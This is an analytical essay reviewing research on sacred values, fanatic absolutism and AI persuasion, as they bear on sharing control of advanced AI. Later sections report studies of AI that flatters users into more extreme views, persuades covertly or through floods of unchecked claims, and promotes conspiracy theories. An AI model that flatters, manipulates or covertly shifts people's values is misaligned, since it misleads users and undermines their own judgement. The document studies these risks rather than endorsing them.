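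Wanting to create hell is also different from refusing to share control of AI. Someone who wants a hell could still accept a settlement that forbade one, and someone who would never punish anybody might insist that her creed govern the whole world. One survey item that came closer to the question of control said that society should always uphold the participant's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. Agreement with this item had a correlation of 0.37 with wanting to create hell (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So the two attitudes overlap, but many people must hold one without the other.

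The authors roughly estimate that there are 500 million to 1 billion ideological fanatics, or 6–12% of humanity. They add up fanatics in four groups, perhaps 400 million Muslims, 200–250 million Christians, 50–400 million extreme ethno-nationalists and 5–50 million communists, then allow for overlap. They mainly use support for ideological violence as a sign of fanaticism, but some of their evidence is weaker. For American Christians, they cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of adults said that the Bible should have a great deal of influence on the country's laws, which a person can want while still accepting election losses.

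### Belief that only one religion is acceptable

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, includes a simpler question about religion. About 90% of respondents in Morocco agreed with the statement *The only acceptable religion is my religion (Q170)* (World Values Survey, 2024). The table compares Morocco with the survey's samples from Ukraine, Chile, Australia and Germany. The figures are unadjusted counts from surveys conducted from 2017 to 2021 and exclude people who gave no answer.

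| Country | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morocco | 60.6% | 29.8% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Ukraine | 9.1% | 22.4% | 31.6% | 15.1% |
| Chile | 4.4% | 16.9% | 48.9% | 23.2% |
| Australia | 4.1% | 6.7% | 31.5% | 54.6% |
| Germany | 3.8% | 6.4% | 28.4% | 56.5% |

The differences between countries are much larger than in the survey about hell. But it isn't clear what people meant by "acceptable". They could have meant acceptable to God, acceptable for themselves, or acceptable for their neighbours to practise. A Moroccan who strongly agrees with the statement might still support religious freedom, as the bishops of the Second Vatican Council did.

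People also differ in how strongly they agree. In the United States in 2017, 12.5% of people strongly agreed with the statement in the World Values Survey's *Whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right (Q169)* (2024), and another 18.3% chose "agree". Some of the second group may hold a less absolute view than the word "always" suggests.

Pew Research Center (2025) came closer to the question of power by asking what role religion should play in a country's laws and in the choice of its leader. It combined four questions into an index of religious nationalism, but applied the index only to followers of each country's historically predominant religion. The index therefore leaves out minorities that might want to impose their own beliefs. And someone who wants religious laws at home may not want to govern anyone abroad.

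To measure refusal to share control of AI, researchers would have to offer people a choice. They could ask whether someone would accept a guaranteed half of the world's resources to use for her own values or gamble on getting all the resources. If she chose the gamble, they could ask whether she would change her mind if the people she would share with promised to protect her holy places. Without questions like these, researchers can't distinguish people who would refuse to share from people who only believe their religion is true.

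Surveys of the public are also weak evidence about the few people who might control powerful AI. If 1% of the public would refuse to share control on any terms, and ten people chosen at random were in charge of the leading systems, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them would refuse. If 10% of the public would refuse, the chance would be about 65%. The people who run AI companies and governments are not a random sample, so they could be more or less willing to share control than either figure suggests.

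### Peace deals in Israel and Palestine

The best-known experiments on how firmly people hold absolute commitments studied people with a great deal to lose. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

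The researchers first separated absolutists from everyone else. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists, meaning they believed that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit to the Jewish people. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return. The other participants also opposed compromise but did not rule it out in every circumstance.

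Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. The researchers randomly assigned a third of each group to read a deal that required a painful compromise, a third to read the same deal with an added material benefit, and a third to read it with a symbolic concession from the other side instead of the material benefit. They ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

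| Group | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
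| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

Adding a material benefit to the deal made people who were not absolutists less angry about it and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The same pattern appeared in all three groups.

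The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, making them less angry about the deal and leading them to expect less support for violent opposition among their own people. The researchers had designed these concessions to make no practical difference. For example, the settlers' deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the settlers gained nothing practical when the Palestinians gave up the claim. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that the parties would carry out the deal.

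Ginges and colleagues report some of these effects as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A symbolic concession multiplied the odds that an absolutist student felt intense anger and disgust by 0.518, the odds that an absolutist settler expressed intense support for violence by 0.25, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. If 30% of each group would have reacted this way to the original deal, the concession would reduce the figure to about 18% for the students, 10% for the settlers and 18% for the refugees.

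Most of the results were statistically clear, although the researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. The weakest result, the average effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence, had a P value of about 0.06, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The material benefits were also modest compared with what very advanced AI might provide. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 each. But in a second version of the deal, the settlers would have gained a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war, and this far larger benefit also made the absolutists angrier.

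A more serious limit is that the researchers measured anger and support for violence but not whether participants would accept a deal. An absolutist who is less angry may still vote against one. The deals were also hypothetical, so participants could express outrage without giving up real money or a real chance of peace.

### What leaders asked for

In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put similar offers to political leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories (*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, 2007). Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace without a right of return. When the researchers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he refused more firmly and said his people did not sell themselves for any amount. He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because something had to be done about the houses and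 land Palestinians had lost.

Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, said he would seriously consider two states along the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He also wanted changes to Palestinian textbooks, and a border that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

Both men wanted recognition first and practical terms afterwards. In the surveys, a symbolic concession alone had softened some people's opposition, but the leaders treated it as a condition for starting to negotiate. They may have been posturing, since they knew the researchers would publish their answers and a leader who seems immovable can demand more. Atran and colleagues respond that nothing the leaders said off the record contradicted their public answers.

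Events followed the same order after Israel's founding in 1948. The country was desperately short of money, but it would not discuss compensation from Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed contrition.

A careless apology can fail. In 2000 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but then complained that unelected officials still controlled its army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told the researchers that his country's leaders took her remarks as a call for a coup.

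### Values that give way

Other psychologists had already found that people who call a value absolute often compromise on it. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a transplant for a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. But if he had to choose between saving one boy and saving another, they admired him for taking his time. Tetlock calls a choice between something sacred and something ordinary a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a tragic one.

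Tetlock also found that describing a taboo trade-off differently could make it more acceptable. Some people who objected to a market in human organs became less opposed once they heard that it would save lives that could not otherwise be saved.

Jonathan Baron, another psychologist, calls values that people refuse to trade "protected values". He and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people with such values would often accept a trade-off if the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. Some also stopped calling a value absolute after trying to think of exceptions.

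Everyday behaviour supports Baron's view. A woman may say that no amount of pleasure could justify a child's death, and still drive to the cinema despite the tiny risk of hitting a child on the way. If she ranked children's lives above everything else without limit, she would stay at home. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, note that many policymakers similarly argue that supposedly sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred", because nobody can devote all her time and energy to a single value.

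Ginges and colleagues designed their study partly to answer this. Most of the earlier participants were North American students considering imaginary situations far from their own lives, and it is easier to change your mind about an imaginary hospital than about a home your family has lost. The two lines of research also differed in what they tested. Baron looked at small risks to a protected value, whereas the settlers and refugees read deals that gave up a large part of what they held sacred. A settler who would never sign away the West Bank might still accept a small risk of losing it, but the study didn't test that.

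### Real money for personal beliefs

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tried to avoid relying on hypothetical questions by paying people to disown their beliefs. They showed 43 adults 62 pairs of opposite statements, on subjects ranging from cola to God and killing an innocent person. Participants chose one statement from each pair, and later could either name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the other or refuse to sell. Two dice set the offer, and anyone whose price was below it sold that answer and received the offered amount. At the end, participants had to sign a document containing their final answers.

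On average, participants put a price on about 59% of their answers. One was willing to sell only 8%, and others all of them. Most answers had either a price of $1 or no price, with few in between. When 28 of the participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96% of the items they had refused to sell. They said they had decided 73% of these items by thinking about right and wrong, compared with 28% of the items they had been willing to sell.

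People refuse to sell some beliefs, and those beliefs are stable. But the experiment can't show that they would refuse at any price. The payment was an average over all the items, sold and unsold, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60 ($100 divided by 62). Even someone who isn't very devout could refuse to deny God for that amount. Signing the document also didn't bind anyone to act on it, so those who sold may have felt they were giving up very little.

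The researchers had also asked participants whether they would hypothetically take money to change the corresponding behaviour, such as giving up their belief in God for life. For every pair of statements, fewer people said yes than later put a price on their answer in the auction. This may be partly because real money is more tempting than hypothetical money and signing is a smaller sacrifice than a lifelong change.

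Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 participants and found that statements people refused to sell produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to recalling rules. They concluded that people treat sacred values as rules about right and wrong and do not weigh costs and benefits. This fits what the participants said about their own reasoning, but each brain area is involved in many tasks, so the scans are weaker evidence than the participants' choices.

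### Devoted actors

Some people go much further than refusing money. Scott Atran, an anthropologist who worked on the studies of peace deals, uses the term "devoted actors" for people who hold sacred values and feel that their identity has merged with their group's. In 2017 Ángel Gómez, Atran and others published interviews with men fighting on the front lines against Islamic State in Iraq, together with online studies of Spanish civilians. They found that people were most willing to make costly sacrifices when they were fused with a group, held its values sacred and would put those values ahead of their families. Fighters also cared more about the spiritual strength of their own side and the enemy's than about numbers or weapons.

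*Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty*, a later paper by a related group of researchers, looks for the same pattern in surveys of 72 people in and around Mosul, 420 in Casablanca, 1,371 Palestinians and 321 people in Lebanon. It concludes that people's sense of spiritual strength matters more than physical strength for their willingness to fight and sacrifice, and that it works through loyalty. The surveys asked people what they would be willing to sacrifice, so they share the weakness of other hypothetical questions. The interviews with fighters are more convincing in this respect because those men were already risking their lives.

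Even devoted actors may respond to people they trust. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, researchers in Barcelona scanned the brains of men who supported a radical Islamist group. When the men rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values, brain areas associated with calculating costs were less active than when they rated other values. One of those areas became active when the men saw that their peers had given different ratings, particularly in men sensitive to peer influence. The researchers took this as a sign that people could become more flexible about how they defend a sacred value, which is different from giving it up.

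In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) argues that governments keep underestimating devotion because they count weapons and soldiers. In 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the American navy secretary told President Roosevelt that Hitler would defeat it in six weeks to two months. The Soviets kept fighting after losing more than a million soldiers. In 2022 the head of American military intelligence admitted he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to resist.

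These cases show that people will fight against terrible odds, but they may do so for reasons other than a sacred value. Hitler had broken a pact with Stalin and offered the Soviets only slavery or death, so they had good reason to keep fighting even if they held nothing sacred. Atran acknowledges that Britain and the Soviet Union may have refused concessions because they couldn't trust Germany to keep a deal, but he thinks this doesn't fully explain why they fought on when France gave up.

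Devoted people also don't necessarily refuse to share power. The Ukrainians and the Soviets were defending their own countries, and a secure settlement that left them alone might have satisfied them. A devoted democrat may be willing to die for a system in which her opponents can win. The difficult cases for an AI settlement are devoted actors whose cause requires them to rule others, and studies of willingness to fight don't distinguish them from other devoted actors.

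Althaus and co-authors describe surrender as a sacred prohibition for Japan's wartime government, yet Japan surrendered in 1945. The government held out after it had lost its navy, its air force and Hiroshima, and gave in only after the second atomic bomb. But the United States also decided to preserve the emperor, because American officials thought showing him respect would make the Japanese less likely to fight to the death. The government may have yielded to overwhelming force, to the prospect of keeping its emperor, or to both.

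### How often researchers have repeated the findings

According to The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, Atran, Ginges and their colleagues found a "backfire effect", in which offers of money make absolutists angrier, in many studies in Israel, the Palestinian territories, Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. In Iran in 2010, people who regarded the country's right to a nuclear programme as sacred were more violently opposed to giving it up if the deal included substantial aid or an easing of sanctions than if it offered neither.

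The range of countries makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one conflict. But the same researchers took part in all of these studies, so the studies are not independent checks on one another, and a flaw in the shared method could have affected them all. The method relies heavily on what people say about how angry they feel and whether they would ever compromise. An absolutist who is used to hearing that his enemies want to buy him off may know what answer his community expects.

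### Whether sacred values are lexical

Psychologists often define sacred values in terms that suggest they outrank everything else. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, describes them as values that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and exchanges. Such a ranking, called lexical priority, would explain why money can't make up for losing a sacred value, but not why an offer of money makes people angrier. Ginges and colleagues conclude that participants' refusal to sell their values doesn't mean those values are infinitely valuable.

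The table compares what the experiments found with what three simple accounts of sacred values would predict.

| Account | Adding money to the deal | Adding a symbolic concession | A tiny risk to the value for a large benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong ordinary preference | Less opposition | No change | Accept |
| Lexical priority | No change | No change | Refuse |
| Rule against selling | More anger | Less anger, if the deal no longer looks like a sale | Often accept |
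| What researchers found | More anger | Less anger | Often accept |

The results best fit a rule against selling, like the one that stops people from selling their parents' grave. Someone who accepts payment for giving up holy land has sold it, but if the other side also gives up something holy, she can see the loss as a shared sacrifice.

A defender of lexical priority could still explain these results by saying that the sacred good includes honour, which is damaged by money and restored by an enemy's apology. But once the sacred good can include whatever people turn out to care about, the theory no longer predicts anything. Atran and Axelrod make the same complaint about economists who explain every refusal of money by saying the person must have valued glory more.

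The evidence consists of group averages, so it can't rule out a minority with truly lexical values. If one absolutist in ten would reject every possible deal and the other nine became calmer after an apology, the group would still look calmer on average. Researchers would have to make each person many different offers to find the one who refuses them all.

### What this means for offers of abundance

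Very advanced AI might create so much wealth that every party could have far more than it has now. Offering a larger share of that wealth should help persuade people who merely have strong preferences, who made up just over half of the settlers and just under half of the students. But absolutists would also hear a public offer, and if they saw it as a bribe, they could become more willing to support violence against the agreement.

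A bigger offer might not make people more willing to compromise. Atran and Axelrod report that when supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers were asked how much compensation a bomber's family should receive, they found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could replace lost wages or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had died for money. Nobody in these studies offered anything close to the wealth that AI might produce, so a large enough sum could still change people's minds.

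The parties to an AI settlement could avoid some of this anger by giving everyone a basic share of the wealth without asking for anything in return, then negotiating separately over what each side holds sacred. A church might accept hospitals and energy as a right that everyone has, but reject them if they were offered in exchange for dropping its claim to govern its members' AI systems.

Unconditional help can still look self-interested. After the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, villagers told researchers that the United States was trying to buy their support, and pointed to its military helicopters and the signs on its aid as evidence. They praised the Cuban doctors, who came without signs or speeches. An AI company that put its name on every free service could face the same suspicion.

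A company may find it harder than a nation to make a symbolic concession. The settlers and refugees became less angry when their enemies gave up something sacred of their own. A company that offers a religious movement a share of its profits may have nothing sacred to give up, so the movement would have no reason to believe that both sides were sacrificing something. The company could apologise for a real wrong or publicly recognise the movement's right to its own way of life, but nobody has tested whether this would work as well.

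Two governments might find it easier to make matching concessions. In 2007 Atran and colleagues suggested that Hamas renounce an article of its covenant that cited a forged antisemitic text, and that Israel renounce the slogan that Palestine had been "a land without people". Leaders on both sides admitted they would be giving up only a falsehood, and agreed that renouncing it could mean a great deal to the other side. The talks stopped when fighting broke out between Palestinian factions in Gaza.

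Negotiators may also have limited time. Iran's nuclear programme is only a few decades old, but by 2010 some Iranians already regarded it as sacred. If people in some country came to see control of its AI in the same way, offering them wealth to share that control could provoke anger that it would not provoke today.

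## Whether argument changes convinced people's minds

If offers of money make absolutists angrier, the other parties could try to change their minds with arguments instead. They might challenge the absolutists' factual beliefs, their confidence in their creed, or their final values, which are the things they want for their own sake.

Changing factual beliefs could be enough for a deal. Two parties who value the prize in proportion to their share can't agree on a split if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a contest that would destroy 20% of the prize, because each would demand at least 56%. If new information lowered both estimates to 53%, each would accept as little as about 42%, and they could split the prize evenly without either doubting its creed.

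The same fall in a party's confidence in its creed would achieve much less. If the value of a share grows with its square root, a party whose confidence fell from 99% to 82% should raise its rival's share from 0.01% to about 5%. A change in final values could remove the conflict altogether, but it is the hardest of the three to bring about honestly.

### Choosing rules for an AI without knowing your position

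Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether people choose different rules for an AI when they don't know how the rules will affect them. In five online studies, 2,508 participants each harvested trees in a group of four, though the other three members were really bots. Participants were told that a bigger harvest would earn them a bigger bonus, but some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant decided whether an AI assistant would help the people with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

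In four of the five studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among people who didn't know their field as among those who did. If half the informed group had chosen to help the worst-off, 69% to 90% of the uninformed group would have done so. The fifth study, which labelled the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no clear effect.

The researchers then assigned participants new fields and asked which rule they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had first chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by that rule. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known it. This suggests that people may stay loyal to a fair rule after they learn that they hold the better position. But a third of those who had chosen without knowing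 their position still abandoned the rule, and the extra round was hypothetical, so the others gave up nothing by keeping it.

None of this shows how people with absolute commitments would choose. The questionnaires asked about politics and attitudes to risk, but not about religion or values participants would refuse to trade. The maximum harvesting bonus was £1.50, and neither rule required anyone to tolerate something they considered evil. The researchers call the work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*.

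The experiment also used a thinner veil than the one Gabriel, who worked on these studies, had proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The tree harvesters kept all their moral beliefs and were ignorant only of which field they would get. They were like a believer who is sure of her creed but doesn't know who will control AI. The results therefore offer some hope that she would choose fair rules before she knows who will win, but they don't show whether she would agree to set her creed aside.

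### Dialogues with people who believe conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether argument changes the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Others talked to the model about a neutral subject. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

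After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, belief had fallen 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again two months later, the effect had not faded.

Most participants still believed the theory, however. In the first experiment, only 27% of those who had discussed it with the AI fell below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was smallest among the people who most resembled absolutists, those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by only 5.8 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. If a party that was 99% sure of its creed lost 5.8 points of confidence, its rival's best share would still be about 0.5%.

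The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News (*Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*) that the longings behind conspiracy beliefs would remain. He compared the theories to junk food: "You eat it, but you’re still hungry." Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon raised the more practical problem of getting entrenched believers to talk to the AI at all, in a commentary quoted in NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*. Paid volunteers will do so, but a religious movement could tell its members not to.

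In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and size. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and still reported a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

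Some of the same researchers later tried the method on newer conspiracy theories, about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that conversations with an AI reduced belief by about seven points among 1,514 Americans, roughly five to seven times the effect of a fact sheet. After a second attempt on Trump two months after the first, participants who had talked to the AI had about half the odds of expecting a cover-up. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death was inconclusive.

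Of these experiments, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, comes closest to testing extremist conviction. Such theories are centuries old and have deep religious and ethnic roots, so it is encouraging that a short conversation can weaken belief in them. But someone can stop believing that Jews control the banks and still hate Jews, so even fully correcting the false belief might leave the hatred that makes a settlement impossible.

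Evidence from outside AI research is disputed. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies found that attempts to correct false beliefs about science failed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

### How long persuasion lasts

Newer AI models can persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for positions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

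The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated to politics. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as people do, the models' advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared.

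The effects of persuasion mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, an AI was much more effective than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Four and a half months later, the AI's persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

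The longer gap could explain the contrast with the conspiracy experiments, or the difference between a factual belief and a political opinion could. Someone who learns that a photograph was faked may remember the fact, but someone who changes their opinion on taxation will hear opposing arguments every week. An absolutist who returned to her church after one conversation would also hear opposing arguments every week. The researchers have not tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

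Persuasion that fades is particularly dangerous when an agreement is hard to undo. A movement's leaders might be persuaded in March to sign an unbreakable contract that they would reject by Christmas. The other parties could wait a year and ask the leaders again before the contract took effect, but they might lose the deal by waiting.

### Moral judgements

Researchers have studied moral judgements less than factual beliefs. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. In one version they pull a switch, and in the other they push a man off a footbridge. After reading counterarguments from an AI, 32% of participants reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% about the footbridge. The study did not compare these with human counterarguments, so the AI may not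 have made the difference. An answer to the trolley problem is also rarely central to someone's life, so the results may not apply to deeper convictions.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with one that didn't. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, while the second had no effect. The shifts were between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation, and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1.

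A sample of 53 is small, and larger studies may well find weaker effects. Even if the result holds, it concerns judgements about particular cases. Participants did not change their minds about how severely people should be punished, which suggests that the shift was narrow. A person can also judge one lie more leniently without giving up any final value.

So the evidence is strongest for factual beliefs and weakest for final values. None of these experiments persuaded anyone to abandon a religion or a political cause, or measured whether participants had become more willing to share power with people they opposed.

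### Giving up violence without giving up the belief

Governments have run programmes to change convicted or captured terrorists, who have far stronger commitments. The psychologist John Horgan distinguishes disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs behind it). Nearly all the former terrorists he interviewed had disengaged, but most had kept their radical views.

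In a meta-analysis, Irina Jugl, Friedrich Lösel and colleagues (2021) screened about 14,000 reports on preventing extremism and found only nine evaluations that met their standards, so there is little good evidence on whether prevention programmes work. On average, the programmes had a moderate positive effect of about half a standard deviation. But most of the studies had weak designs, and the review covered prevention in general, so it doesn't show that the same methods would change a committed fanatic.

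One of the better studies of committed fighters followed detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) found that detainees given a full rehabilitation programme, including education and job training, became less extreme over a year than those given a minimal one. But the Tigers had just lost the war, in 2009, and most of their leaders, and people in custody have good reason to give the answers their captors want.

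Most convicted terrorists don't return to terrorism, whatever programme they attend. The researcher Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5% of 557 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium returned to it. This low rate makes it hard to show that a programme works. If 5% of people would reoffend without a programme and 2.5% with it, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few countries have released that many terrorists.

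A shared settlement may need only disengagement. If the other parties judge a movement by its conduct, its members can keep believing that everyone should follow their creed. A cleric who convinces a militant that God forbids killing civilians, or that God will bring victory in his own time, changes the militant's belief about means but not his goal. This asks much less of the militant than apostasy would, and he can accept it without shame in front of his friends.

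But a person who has disengaged still has a motive to return to violence. Saudi Arabia paired detainees with clerics and helped them find jobs and wives, and officials at first claimed almost complete success. Yet 11 of the 85 people on the government's 2009 list of most wanted terrorism suspects had been through the programme after leaving the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. In 2019 Usman Khan, who had taken part in two British programmes, killed two people at a prisoner education event in London where he was an invited guest.

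A country can survive a 5% relapse rate among individuals, although each attack is terrible, but a single relapse by a party with a very powerful system might end a settlement over AI. The other parties could accept a party that had disengaged without changing its beliefs only if inspections would reveal a relapse early enough for them to stop it. A real change of belief would reassure them more, but a party could fake one as easily as Khan did.

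### When persuasion becomes manipulation

An argument strong enough to move a fanatic may be manipulation, but its large effect doesn't prove that it is. On a common philosophical view, persuasion gives someone reasons she can assess for herself, while manipulation gets around her judgement, often by deceiving her. Good reasons can overturn a firm belief at once, as when a woman who is certain that her son died in a war sees him walk through the door.

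The conspiracy experiments mostly meet this standard. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and it responded to the evidence they gave. The NZ Herald reports that a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims true. The experiment on moral scenarios fails the standard, because participants didn't know that the chatbot was trying to influence them and found it no more convincing than the neutral chatbot.

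The debating experiments are harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders succeeded by making many factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI models made about 37 per conversation. Participants could barely tell who was misinforming them, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false hardly correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. A person who gives in because she can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes hasn't really assessed the reasons.

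Final values are the most troubling case, because no event can prove them wrong. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoned argument without emotional force often failed to change moral positions, since people rely heavily on intuition and feeling. An AI that did change them might therefore be doing it by influencing people's feelings. This needn't be manipulative. A novel about slavery can change a reader's values by showing her something true that she had never imagined. But a writer with the same skill could make her sympathize with almost anything.

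One possible safeguard is a rule of reciprocity, under which a party may use a method of persuasion on its rivals' members only if it would let its rivals use that method on its own members. A church might let its members hear accurate arguments from an openly identified AI if its missionaries had equal access to everyone else. It would be very unlikely to accept covert conversations that change people's values. If it discovered its rivals holding such conversations, it could reasonably treat them as an attack and fight while it still had followers.

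### Recruitment by fanatics

Fanatics can use persuasive AI too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the study found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

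Some of the results favoured accuracy. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. Hearing the case against a theory also noticeably changed the mock social media posts people wrote, while hearing the case for it hardly changed them. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

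These protections depend on who runs the AI. A regime that trains its own model can leave them out, and it can prevent its citizens from hearing a correction. Fanatics also need to persuade fewer people than their opponents do. If one conversation in a thousand produced a recruit willing to use violence, a million conversations would produce a thousand. Supporters of a settlement could make it safe by persuasion alone only if they convinced nearly everyone who could threaten it.

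Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to the most persuasive AI models, the companies that build them will gain power, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for. A company that wanted to control AI could have its models argue that others should accept its control. Persuasion would then be a way to win control, and the other parties would have as much reason to want limits on it as on weapons.

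### Assistants that agree with their users

An AI can strengthen a creed without arguing for it, by agreeing with the people who hold it. Developers train assistants partly on users' approval, and users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), more than 3,000 people discussed political topics with chatbots. They preferred a flattering chatbot to one that challenged them. Those who talked to the flattering one came away with more extreme and more certain views, while those who were challenged became more moderate and less certain.

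Suppose a man who is undecided about a creed discusses it with an AI assistant. He treats each answer that supports the creed as slight evidence for it, 10% more likely if the creed is true than if it is false. After 50 such answers, he will be more than 99% sure. But if the assistant would have agreed with whatever he said, its answers were not evidence, and he should still be undecided. A leader who uses such an assistant every day could become certain in this way without anyone trying to persuade him.

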